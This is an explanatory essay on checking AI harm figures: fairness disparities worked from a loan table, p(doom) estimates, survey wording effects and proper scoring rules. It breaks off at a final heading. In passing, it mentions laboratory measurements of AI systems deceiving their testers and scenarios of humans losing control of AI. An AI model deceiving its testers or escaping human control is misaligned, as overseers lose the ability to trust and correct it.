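# Can AI harm figures be checked? Measured disparities and probabilities of catastrophe

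## What it means to check a disparity or a probability

Arguments about harm from AI use two kinds of number. A disparity is a difference between groups in how a system treats them or how often it makes errors about them, such as a higher rate of wrongful loan refusals for one group of applicants than for another. A subjective probability is a number from 0% to 100% for how strongly a person believes that something will happen, such as AI causing human extinction before 2100. Critics on the AI ethics side hold that anyone can check a disparity against data but nobody can check a probability of extinction. "Check" has more than one meaning in that claim, and disparities and probabilities differ in how well they can be checked under each meaning.

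### A disparity

Suppose a lender tests a system that flags loan applicants as likely to default. The lender lends to all 200 applicants, flagged or not, and waits to see who repays. The applicants belong to two groups of 100.

| | Repaid, flagged | Repaid, not flagged | Defaulted, flagged | Defaulted, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 18 | 42 | 28 | 12 |
| Group B | 12 | 68 | 14 | 6 |

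A false positive is a person whom the system flagged but who then repaid. The false positive rate is the share of such people among everyone who repaid. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, expresses it as the probability that the prediction is 1 given that the outcome is 0. In group A, 60 people repaid and the system had flagged 18 of them, so the rate is 18/60, or 30%. In group B it is 12/80, or 15%. The disparity is 15 percentage points, and borrowers who repaid were twice as likely to have been flagged in group A as in group B.

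The same 200 people yield other disparities. The system flagged 46% of group A and 26% of group B, a gap of 20 points. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) defines disparity this way, as a difference in the share of each group that a system selects. Among the people who did default, the system flagged 28 of 40 in group A and 14 of 20 in group B, which is 70% of each, so there is no gap. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) lists several standards of fairness between groups. This system would meet "equal opportunity", which requires only equal rates of correct flags, but fail "equalized odds", which also requires equal false positive rates. The arithmetic is beyond dispute in each case, but recounting can't settle which gap matters.

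A fairness audit measures disparities in a system's decisions or errors. In the best-known audit, the American newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The false positive rate was higher for Black defendants than for white ones, according to the course notes *Classifier performance & fairness (2)*.

### A subjective probability

The statement "there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100" is not based on a count of past cases, because nobody has a list of a hundred comparable centuries, ten of which ended with AI causing human extinction.

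For some probabilities such a list exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the simplest frequency view, on which the probability of an attribute is the proportion of cases in some set that have it. The set is called the reference class, and it contains the past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. An insurer pricing a driver's accident risk might start with all drivers in the same city, then narrow the class by age or type of car. The choice of class affects the estimate. A philosophy professor who wonders whether he will live to 80 belongs to the classes of men, non-smokers and philosophy professors, and the proportion who reach 80 presumably differs between them.

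The frequency view also has trouble with events that happen only once. A fair coin tossed once lands heads in either 0% or 100% of its tosses. A presidential election happens once, yet people still want to say that a candidate has a 60% chance of winning. The subjective view allows this because it treats the number as the strength of a belief. One traditional way to measure that strength is through betting. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability regards ten pence as the fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays one pound if the event happens.

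Such beliefs still have to meet some constraints. If a person gives 10% to extinction through AI by 2100 but only 5% to extinction from any cause by 2100, an opponent can sell them a £1 bet on the first for ten pence and buy a £1 bet on the second from them for five. The opponent keeps at least five pence whatever happens, because the second bet pays whenever the first does. (This ignores the problem that nobody would be left to settle the bets after extinction.) Philosophers call a set of beliefs coherent if nobody can exploit it like this. A person can fail this test, but it is a weak one. The orthodox version of the subjective view adds only a rule for revising beliefs as evidence comes in. In the Encyclopedia's example, a person can satisfy the rules of coherence while giving a probability of 1 to the proposition that the sentence they are reading rules the universe.

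"p(doom)" is the informal name for a person's subjective probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, a mostly online community with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and became widely known in 2023. Some people count only the death of every human as doom, while others, as Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The estimates Scribner collects vary widely. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no figure but thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, Elon Musk has said around 20%, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%.

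The deadline also varies, and some estimates don't give one. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post but a few lines later restates it as a chance of more than 10% by 2030, about six years too early. Two people who both say "ten percent" may mean very different levels of risk if their deadlines differ. If the risk were the same every year, 10% per decade would compound to about 54% by 2100, whereas 10% by 2100 would be only 1.4% per decade.

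### Three senses of "verifiable"

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used the city's parish death records to work out how long its inhabitants could expect to live. He calculated that about 36 of every 100 children born in London would die before their sixth birthday. The Cosmos Institute contrasts this kind of number with p(doom) and mentions two ways Graunt's contemporaries could have tested it. They could have repeated his calculations using the same records, or waited for the next year's records to see whether the figure held.

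Those are two senses in which a number can be verifiable, and forecasting adds another:

- A number is *repeatable* if another person can redo the calculation from the same material and get the same answer.
- It is *correctable* if new data could show it to be wrong.
- It is *resolvable* if the outcome it refers to will itself arrive, with someone there to compare the two.

The last term comes from forecasting, where a question resolves when its outcome is known and the forecast can be scored. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores public forecasts, asks for questions whose terms a community could apply in the same way before and after the event. By that standard, "When will the United States collapse?" is a bad question. If the facts remain too unclear, or if events overturn an assumption behind the question, Metaculus closes it without scoring anyone's forecast.

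A weather forecast is an example of a probability that can be checked. The National Weather Service's *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* explains that when American forecasters give a 30% chance of showers on Tuesday, they mean a 30% chance that at least a hundredth of an inch of rain will fall at one particular point within a stated period, typically twelve hours. By Tuesday evening, the forecast can be resolved by checking whether a gauge at that point holds that much water.

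A single dry or wet day does not show that a 30% forecast of rain was wrong, but many such forecasts can be checked together. A meteorologist quoted in NPR's *Confusion with a chance of clarity* (2014) explains a 20% chance of rain as rain in two of every ten weather situations like the one at hand. Suppose a forecaster says 30% on a hundred separate days. The forecasts look sound if it rains on 28 of them, but if it rains on 60, they were too low, and bad luck is not a plausible explanation. A forecaster is well calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 20% of the events given a 20% chance happen. (Writers on fairness use the same word when they require the match to hold within each group separately.) The check doesn't require knowing how the forecaster reached 30%, so it also works for a forecast based on experience and a look at the sky, with no calculation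 that anyone could repeat.

Anyone who has the data can repeat the calculation of a disparity. With the table of 200 borrowers, they will get 30%, 15% and a gap of 15 points. ProPublica worked with records from Broward County, Florida, which the University of Toronto lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning* describe as unusually open with its data. When a company keeps its decisions private, outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

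Whether new data can correct a disparity depends on what the disparity is used to claim. As a description of those 200 people, the 15-point gap can be wrong only if the records contain a mistake. But most audits are meant to describe the system, including how it will treat the next applicants, and there chance affects the result. With 60 and 80 repaying borrowers, the usual formula for the difference between two proportions gives a 95% range of roughly 1 to 29 points. A second trial could easily find a gap of 5 points, or of 25. All 200 people had repaid or defaulted before anyone calculated a rate, so the gap is based on actual outcomes rather than predictions, provided that the records give those outcomes correctly.

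An extinction forecast is repeatable only in part, and often not at all. If a forecaster multiplies stated probabilities for a series of stated steps, others can redo the calculation, although they may be unable to confirm its inputs. They can't do this for a figure someone reached by intuition, because there is no calculation to redo. It is harder to say whether a forecast is correctable, because there is no frequency of past extinctions by AI to compare it with, and people disagree about whether observations short of the catastrophe could show that a given number is too high or too low.

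Forecasts of human extinction are hard to check because no one would be left to record that it had happened. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made expert forecasts accountable, which was to tie each one to an objective measure, then "set a deadline and wait." Harford notes that waiting works less well when the forecast is about the death of all humans. The Metaculus question *Human extinction by 2100* (jzima, 2017), for example, covers extinction from any cause, shows a forecast of 1%, and resolves on 2 January 2100. Whenever the question can be scored, the answer will be "no", so the lowest forecast will look best whatever the risk was. Good Judgment Open told participants from the start that it would not score forecasts on its question *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022). Bets have a similar problem.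 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man in Britain bet on the world ending during the solar eclipse of August 1999 and was due a million pounds if he won, which he could not have collected.

Only extinction would leave no one to check the forecast. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people able to record it, and so might some of the outcomes that Scribner lists under "doom," such as a collapse of civilization. Forecasts of those events could be checked, but too late to help anyone decide whether to prevent them, and a single case would provide little evidence about whether 10% had been the right number.

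### The dispute

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects to governments relying on forecasts of AI extinction, but not to forecasting as an academic activity, and allows that companies may find the forecasts useful. Shendruk objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific and gives a claim authority it has not earned. Others think that people facing a risk of this size have to reason with such probabilities, however rough. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) professes great uncertainty about the danger but still calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, which would surely be worth doing. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for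 work on neural networks, puts p(doom) at 10% to 20%, but told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such a probability is "really just making a wild guess."

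## The charge that catastrophe probabilities are rhetoric

Calling catastrophe probabilities rhetoric is a more serious charge than calling them guesses, because a person can offer even a wild guess in good faith. Critics who make the charge have different complaints. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that nobody has given the public adequate grounds for any particular probability of AI extinction. The Cosmos Institute argues that a p(doom) is not a falsifiable claim about the world. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), study the community that produces many of these figures and treat forecasting as one of the practices that sustain it.

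### Past cases, theory and judgment

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting past cases, by deriving the probability from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

Past cases are a good guide to the next one when similar causes produce both. Coin tosses meet that condition almost perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that for car accidents, the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. They quote Tetlock on Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015, which could count as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions,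 the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that these cases provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) or lose control of it.

Doubts about giving probabilities to unique events are much older than AI. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among the doubters, but also present the opposing view that every event is unique in some way, depending on how one defines its reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this opposing view, describing the difference between a car accident and extinction caused by AI as one of degree, though a very large one.

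Even a long record of harms may include nothing close to extinction in scale. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal uses a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a regular curve, which titotal extends to cover the whole human population. This gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorism causes human extinction in the next 50 years, a figure titotal advises against believing. The recorded death tolls span about three orders of magnitude and the extension adds seven more, so a slight downward bend in the curve could make the result a thousand times smaller. Extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny probability too, but it would describe today's systems and not the ones people worry about.

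A theory can sometimes fill the gap, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of an asteroid impact. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Forecasters have nothing comparable for AI. Some estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain. That assumption is much weaker than those about asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

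Some forecasters instead break the event into steps and multiply the probabilities. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which multiplies out to about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the connection between stages, because a candidate strong enough to survive one is more likely to survive the next. Anyone could repeat Silver's multiplication, but that would not have exposed such a mistake.

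The remaining basis for a probability is judgment, which a forecaster might defend by pointing to an excellent record, even if they can't show their working. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with the example of a forecaster who has called many elections correctly and now announces that aliens will land within a year. Few people would act on that forecast, despite the record. They add that a habit of exaggerating very small risks hardly affects a forecaster's score, so even a long record may not reveal it. A careful forecaster must also allow for the chance that their own model is wrong. No model can supply that probability, so the final figure comes from judgment even when a model exists.

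None of this shows that a figure of 10% is too high. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion also depends on the political premise that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't expect someone who offers odds on a horse race to give reasons, because listeners can ignore the odds. But a government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly must, in their view, explain why to everyone who would have benefited from them, and "a forecaster said 10%" is not an explanation. This premise is why they object to using these probabilities in public policy while accepting that people can, in principle, assign probabilities to unique events.

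### Can a p(doom) be wrong?

The Cosmos Institute objects in principle to putting a probability on catastrophe, because nothing that happens could show the figure to be wrong. Someone whose p(doom) is 30% has allowed for both a catastrophe and a good outcome, so neither would refute the estimate.

Put that way, the argument would also rule out weather forecasts. The Cosmos Institute avoids this result by accepting calibration over many forecasts as a test, but there are no comparable forecasts with which to test a p(doom) this way. The weakness of catastrophe probabilities is therefore the lack of feedback, which not all subjective probabilities share.

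The Cosmos Institute also borrows the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that the choice of reference class is a problem for every interpretation of probability, although people usually treat it as a problem only for the frequency view. Before anyone can give a probability to a one-off event, they have to decide what kind of event it is. Extinction through AI might be an example of a new technology going wrong, of a catastrophe befalling a species, or of an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description leads to a different number, and the Cosmos Institute sees no principled way to choose. So a defender can't avoid this problem by saying that p(doom) only expresses a personal belief.

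If Hájek is right, though, insurers have the same problem, so the argument doesn't apply only to p(doom). Insurers are protected because they find out when they have chosen badly, as claims come in higher than expected. This objection, too, is therefore about the lack of such feedback for p(doom).

The Cosmos Institute supports the same point with better evidence by comparing estimates of AI catastrophe with estimates of COVID-19 deaths. If an epidemiologist in early 2020 had estimated that 10% of infected people would die, when the right figure was nearer 1%, hospital data would soon have exposed the mistake. Researchers can measure how often an AI system deceives its testers in a laboratory, but they have no tested model for converting those measurements into a probability of extinction. Someone can swap a story about deceptive AI for one about competition over resources and raise their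 estimate from 5% to 7.5%, and no data would contradict them.

The blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He gives the example of Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, estimating a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. He argues that this number is useful because the team is well calibrated, other good forecasters would arrive at a similar figure, and the figure rises or falls sensibly with the news. An oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who picked a number at random. Alexander suggests that anyone who still refuses to call it a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

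Alexander then applies the word to a 20% chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100, but this forecast lacks some of the useful properties. Nobody can test the calibration of extinction forecasts, and independent estimates have not converged. The Cosmos Institute's examples range from the investor Marc Andreessen's 0% to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's 95% or more. People can still update an extinction forecast in response to news, although they disagree about which news should change it and by how much. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment, but maintains that a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion. The Cosmos Institute replies that a rough heuristic has no place in an expected value calculation, and that anyone who wants to use the number that way should meet the standards for serious inputs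 to policy.

### From uncheckable to rhetorical

A number can be uncheckable without being rhetorical. Someone who privately puts the risk at 10% and changes career because of it isn't trying to persuade anybody. To show that a figure is rhetoric, a critic needs evidence about how people use it, such as evidence that speakers choose it for its effect on an audience or on their own standing, or that listeners give it more weight than the reasons behind it deserve. Both are claims about human behaviour that researchers can investigate.

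Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment to the cause of AI safety. Some supporters of that cause agree. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay by a writer who wants to slow down AI development, calls the term a shibboleth and complains that people use high figures as in-group signals. It also calls p(doom) "an extremely ineffective rhetorical tactic", because outsiders find explicit probabilities strange and dismiss the warning along with the number. The essay points out that climate campaigners convinced much of the world without centring their case on specific probabilities.

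*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking people for their probability of AI catastrophe as a quick way to sort them. According to the paper, an employee at a leading AI company who answers "less than 1%" probably doesn't know the arguments or is "maybe dumb in some ways", whereas the conversation with someone who answers 80% can go straight to what to do. The calibration of these answers is "not interesting" on this view, and the discussion that follows is what matters. This is a candid account of using the number to judge people, and it suggests why a newcomer might hesitate to give a low one.

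The same essay puts its author's p(doom) at about 80% and attributes most of the other 20% to the possibility that the US government prevents anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. The 80% therefore already accounts for possible government action, so it is not the risk of doing nothing, which the author would put higher. One commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thinks there is no clean way to define that risk for AI. A scientist can estimate the danger from an asteroid if people do nothing, but AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make their products controllable for ordinary commercial reasons, so it is unclear what "doing nothing" would mean.

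Tournament data offer a more systematic test of motives. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked specialists and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) to judge both near and distant threats. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years, when they could soon have been proved wrong. This pattern fits the charge of rhetoric, since people might be less careful when feedback is further away. But it doesn't establish the charge, because one would expect the same pattern from people who sincerely believe that today's AI is fairly safe and that much more capable systems won't be.

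Ahmed and colleagues describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examine how it produces knowledge in four places: online forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that community building and knowledge production reinforce each other, and that understanding this is essential to evaluating the community's claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on their work to warn about heavy reliance on trust and reputation and the risk that everyone comes to think alike.

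A belief can have social causes and still be true. Climate scientists also have conferences, friends and reputations to protect. But social causes affect how much weight agreement deserves. titotal imagines a well-known thinker who suggests 5% for some new danger. A few colleagues remember the figure and give something close to it, others see that several clever people have said about 5%, and before long 5% is the moderate position. A survey would then record dozens of estimates that all derive from one guess. If the first thinker had said 0.1%, the survey might well have found 0.1%.

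### How the question changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament that Karger and colleagues analysed, found that the probabilities the public gave for human extinction depended on how the question was asked. This suggests that the answers did not come from settled beliefs. The institute first asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

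| Median answer | First survey | "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The figure for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and the one for AI by a factor of 600,000. titotal attributes the gap to anchoring, the tendency of uncertain estimates to stay near numbers people already have in mind. Examples about lightning may pull answers down, but percentages may push them up, because people rarely use percentages below 1% in everyday life. The experiment doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth, but at least one of them is wrong by a factor of several hundred. It also can't isolate the cause of the change, because the institute altered the format and added the examples at the same time.

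Other surveys have steered people through the answers they offered. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley of more than two thousand people in several countries, in which the lowest possible answer was 1%. Anyone who thought extinction had a one-in-a-million chance had to overstate it at least ten-thousandfold. The answers also had verbal labels, such as "No chance, almost no chance" for 1 in 100. The label for 2 in 10 was "Slight possibility", so a person who chose that description was recorded as giving extinction a 20% chance.

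A campaigner and a sceptic could also quote very different probabilities from the same survey, both accurately, if one used the mean and the other the median. In several 2017 surveys by Spencer Greenberg, which the same post reviews, the median estimate of the probability of extinction within 50 years lay between 0.00001% and 1%, but the means lay between 11% and 18%. The means were so much higher because a minority of respondents, also between 11% and 18%, answered 50% or more.

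Wording also affected experts' answers, though far less than in the public survey. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and put differently worded questions to different groups. The median answer was 5% when they asked about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% when they asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. No individual researcher contradicted themselves, because each group saw only one of these wordings, but the more vivid question produced the higher number. Grace and colleagues cite the public survey among the limits of their own work. They doubt that more examples of rare events would lower their respondents' answers drastically, because researchers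 who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures. Nobody has yet tested this inference by giving AI researchers the "1 in X" version.

The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median answer in the 40–60% range to a question adapted from the researchers' survey. The audience had chosen to attend, but their answers may also reflect the changed wording, the use of ranges instead of a blank space, and more than two years of rapid AI progress since the researchers' survey. The event's survey can't separate these influences.

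In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute lists better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts among the topics it wants to study next. Until someone finds such methods, a 5% chance of extinction reported in a public poll will depend partly on how the pollster asked the question.

### Numbers or words

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who give up numbers will use words instead, and that words are worse. Alexander points out that "very unlikely" describes both humans reaching Pluto by 2050 and humans reaching the Andromeda galaxy, although the second would require overturning known physics. A percentage scale can already mark the difference, so there is no need to invent more phrases. Intelligence agencies have struggled with the vagueness of such phrases for decades. When the CIA veteran Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO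 officers what percentages they attached to common expressions of likelihood, the officers disagreed widely.

Numerical forecasts made changes in opinion easier to track before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On January 28, 2022, President Biden was calling an invasion a "distinct possibility". Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 45% that day, up from 34% in mid-December, and at 70% by February 11. Readers could follow the change from week to week and, after Russia invaded on February 24, ask who had been too slow to raise their estimate. A published p(doom) also lets people see whether someone has changed their mind, but they can't check whether the change was right, because the question hasn't resolved.

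Numbers don't guarantee understanding either. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor report that this bewildered experts. They say 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they themselves would call techno-optimism, which puts their own limit near 0.015%. They conclude that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, and policymakers then turn those numbers back into vague fears. They want to drop the "charade of quantification", and they praise the Center for AI Safety's short public statement on extinction risk for its bluntness, though they disagree with it.

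Khan's remark also counts against the charge. If she had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have learned that she put the chance of catastrophe at roughly one in seven, and a disagreement would have stayed hidden.

The format of a probability also affects how people react to it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find a "5% chance" less alarming than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" less alarming than "5 in 100", although all three are equal. A speaker can therefore frighten or reassure people by choosing a format, without changing the risk. The review recommends giving the same figure in several formats, which leaves speakers less room to do this.

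Critics also complain that a percentage suggests knowledge the speaker doesn't have. Alexander answers that a probability isn't meant to convey how much someone knows. A person can reasonably give a 50% chance of heads both to a fair coin and to one they suspect is biased without knowing which way. Listeners who care about the evidence can ask for it. Alexander regards a sentence such as "Yoshua Bengio's p(doom) is 20%" as a pointer to the arguments that persuaded Bengio, a leading AI researcher, like saying that climate scientists believe in global warming. But climate scientists broadly agree, and they have tested many of their models against measurements, so their belief is evidence even for people who never read the papers. Bengio's figure may be an excellent reason to read his arguments, but it is weaker evidence on its own, because other researchers who know the same arguments give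 very different figures.

People can also confuse ignorance with risk. titotal describes an imaginary friend, Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance at 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's figure about 700 times too high.

### The burden of proof

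People who refuse to give a probability still have to act, and their actions imply something about the risk. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that decision-makers already rely on implicit forecasts. A minister who spends nothing on a danger has in effect judged that it is small or that money wouldn't help. A judgment that the risk is negligible is also an estimate, and nobody has checked it against past extinctions either.

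Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's critics say that the two estimate the probability of catastrophe themselves. This is partly unfair, because they recommend policies that would be worthwhile "even if the risk is negligible" without claiming that it is. But they also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is a judgment about how a policy changes the probability of an unprecedented event, and they have no more past cases to base it on than their opponents do. A reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

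Narayanan and Kapoor answer the general objection in a footnote. They acknowledge that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk as well as to overestimate it, but they examine only overestimation because advocates are using high estimates to justify limits on people's freedom. They think people who ask for such limits must defend their estimates, and they would want the same scrutiny of low estimates if people someday used those to justify restrictions.

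This is a familiar rule in liberal politics about who has to justify a policy. It doesn't tell us how large the risk is, and under it, the absence of restrictions needs no defence. But a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and someone who fears that risk could ask the company for the same kind of justification that Narayanan and Kapoor ask of the state.

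## How forecasts are scored, and what very small probabilities do to the score

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that telling a forecaster who slightly exaggerates small risks from a perfect one would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another. These estimates assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same questions about rare events, roughly a thousand forecasts are enough.

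### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability of the event and x is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, or log score, depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. Lower is better for both scores as written here, but some writers reverse the signs. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

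Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain, but considers saying 90% to sound more decisive. The "expected" columns weight each penalty by the forecaster's real belief.

| Report | Brier, rain | Brier, dry | Brier, expected | Log, rain | Log, dry | Log, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |

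The bolder report does better if it rains, but worse on average under both rules. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters always expect their best score from reporting what they really believe. For a forecaster who believes q and reports p, the proof takes one line for each rule:

- Brier: the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q.
- Log: the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), is negative below q and positive above it, so the minimum is at p = q.

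Some reasonable-looking rules fail. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the forecaster in the example would expect a penalty of 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%, and so would do best to claim certainty.

The way a competition gives out rewards can also remove a proper rule's incentive to report honest probabilities. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, the mathematician MacKay (2025) describes leading his department's football forecasting tournament with a few games left. To protect his lead, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. A prize for first place rewards this tactic, but a payment proportional to the score doesn't. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the full scoring rule on Good Judgment Open is not proper, although it is based on the Brier score. In some situations,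 a forecaster with correct beliefs can expect a better score by entering a much higher probability than they believe.

Calibration alone is a poorer test than either score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a hundred cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. This second forecaster is less well calibrated, since one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but the forecasts are more useful. The second forecaster also does better on both scores. Over the hundred questions, the log penalties add up to 5.6 for the first forecaster and 3.2 for the second, and the Brier penalties to 0.99 and 0.85.

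The two rules differ most for forecasts near zero. A Brier penalty can't exceed 1, but someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite log penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. *The problem with the Brier score* objects that the Brier score is too lenient on such forecasts. If an event has a true probability of 10%, a forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 25%, because 0% is closer to 10%. The log score favours the 25% forecast.

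### Forecasters F and G

A proper scoring rule guarantees the right ranking only on average, so luck can outweigh skill over a limited number of questions. MacKay compares a forecaster whose probabilities are always 10 percentage points off with an imaginary one who knows the true probabilities. For events with a true probability of about 50%, the worse forecaster has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won his own tournament by an average of 0.002 per match, about a tenth of the margin he thinks would show real superiority, and concludes that he probably got lucky.

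Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment concerns a much smaller error. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. Forecaster G also knows it but never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G answer different sets of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each must make before F has a 95% chance of having the better average score.

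G's floor, ε, is 0.01 here. The two forecasters differ only on events whose true probability p is below ε, which make up a fraction ε of all events. On each of those events, G's expected Brier score is higher by (ε − p)², which averages ε²/3 when p is spread evenly between 0 and ε.

With the log score, G's penalty is about ε − p larger than F's when such an event does not happen. When the event does happen, which has probability p, G's penalty is ln(ε/p) smaller, because G gave it a higher probability than F did. Averaged over the affected questions, G's extra penalty is ε/2 − ε/4 = ε/4. Since only a fraction ε of questions are affected, F's average advantage over all questions is ε³/3 with the Brier score and ε²/4 with the log score. For a 1% floor, these are about 0.0000003 and 0.000025, respectively.

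Chance variation in the scores is far larger than F's advantage. If a single score has variance V, an average over N forecasts typically strays from its expected value by √(V/N). This must be smaller than F's advantage for the advantage to stand out, so N must be at least on the order of V divided by the advantage squared. The advantage scales as ε² for the log score and ε³ for the Brier score, so N scales as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶. With ε = 0.01, that is on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the log score and a trillion for the Brier score.

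Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the constants and take the variance V to be about 0.1 for both rules. The exact variances are 1/4 for the log score and 7/180 for the Brier score. With these and the other constants included, each forecaster would need to make about 2 billion forecasts under the log score and 2 trillion under the Brier score, so if anything they understate the difficulty of the comparison.

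### The same questions for both

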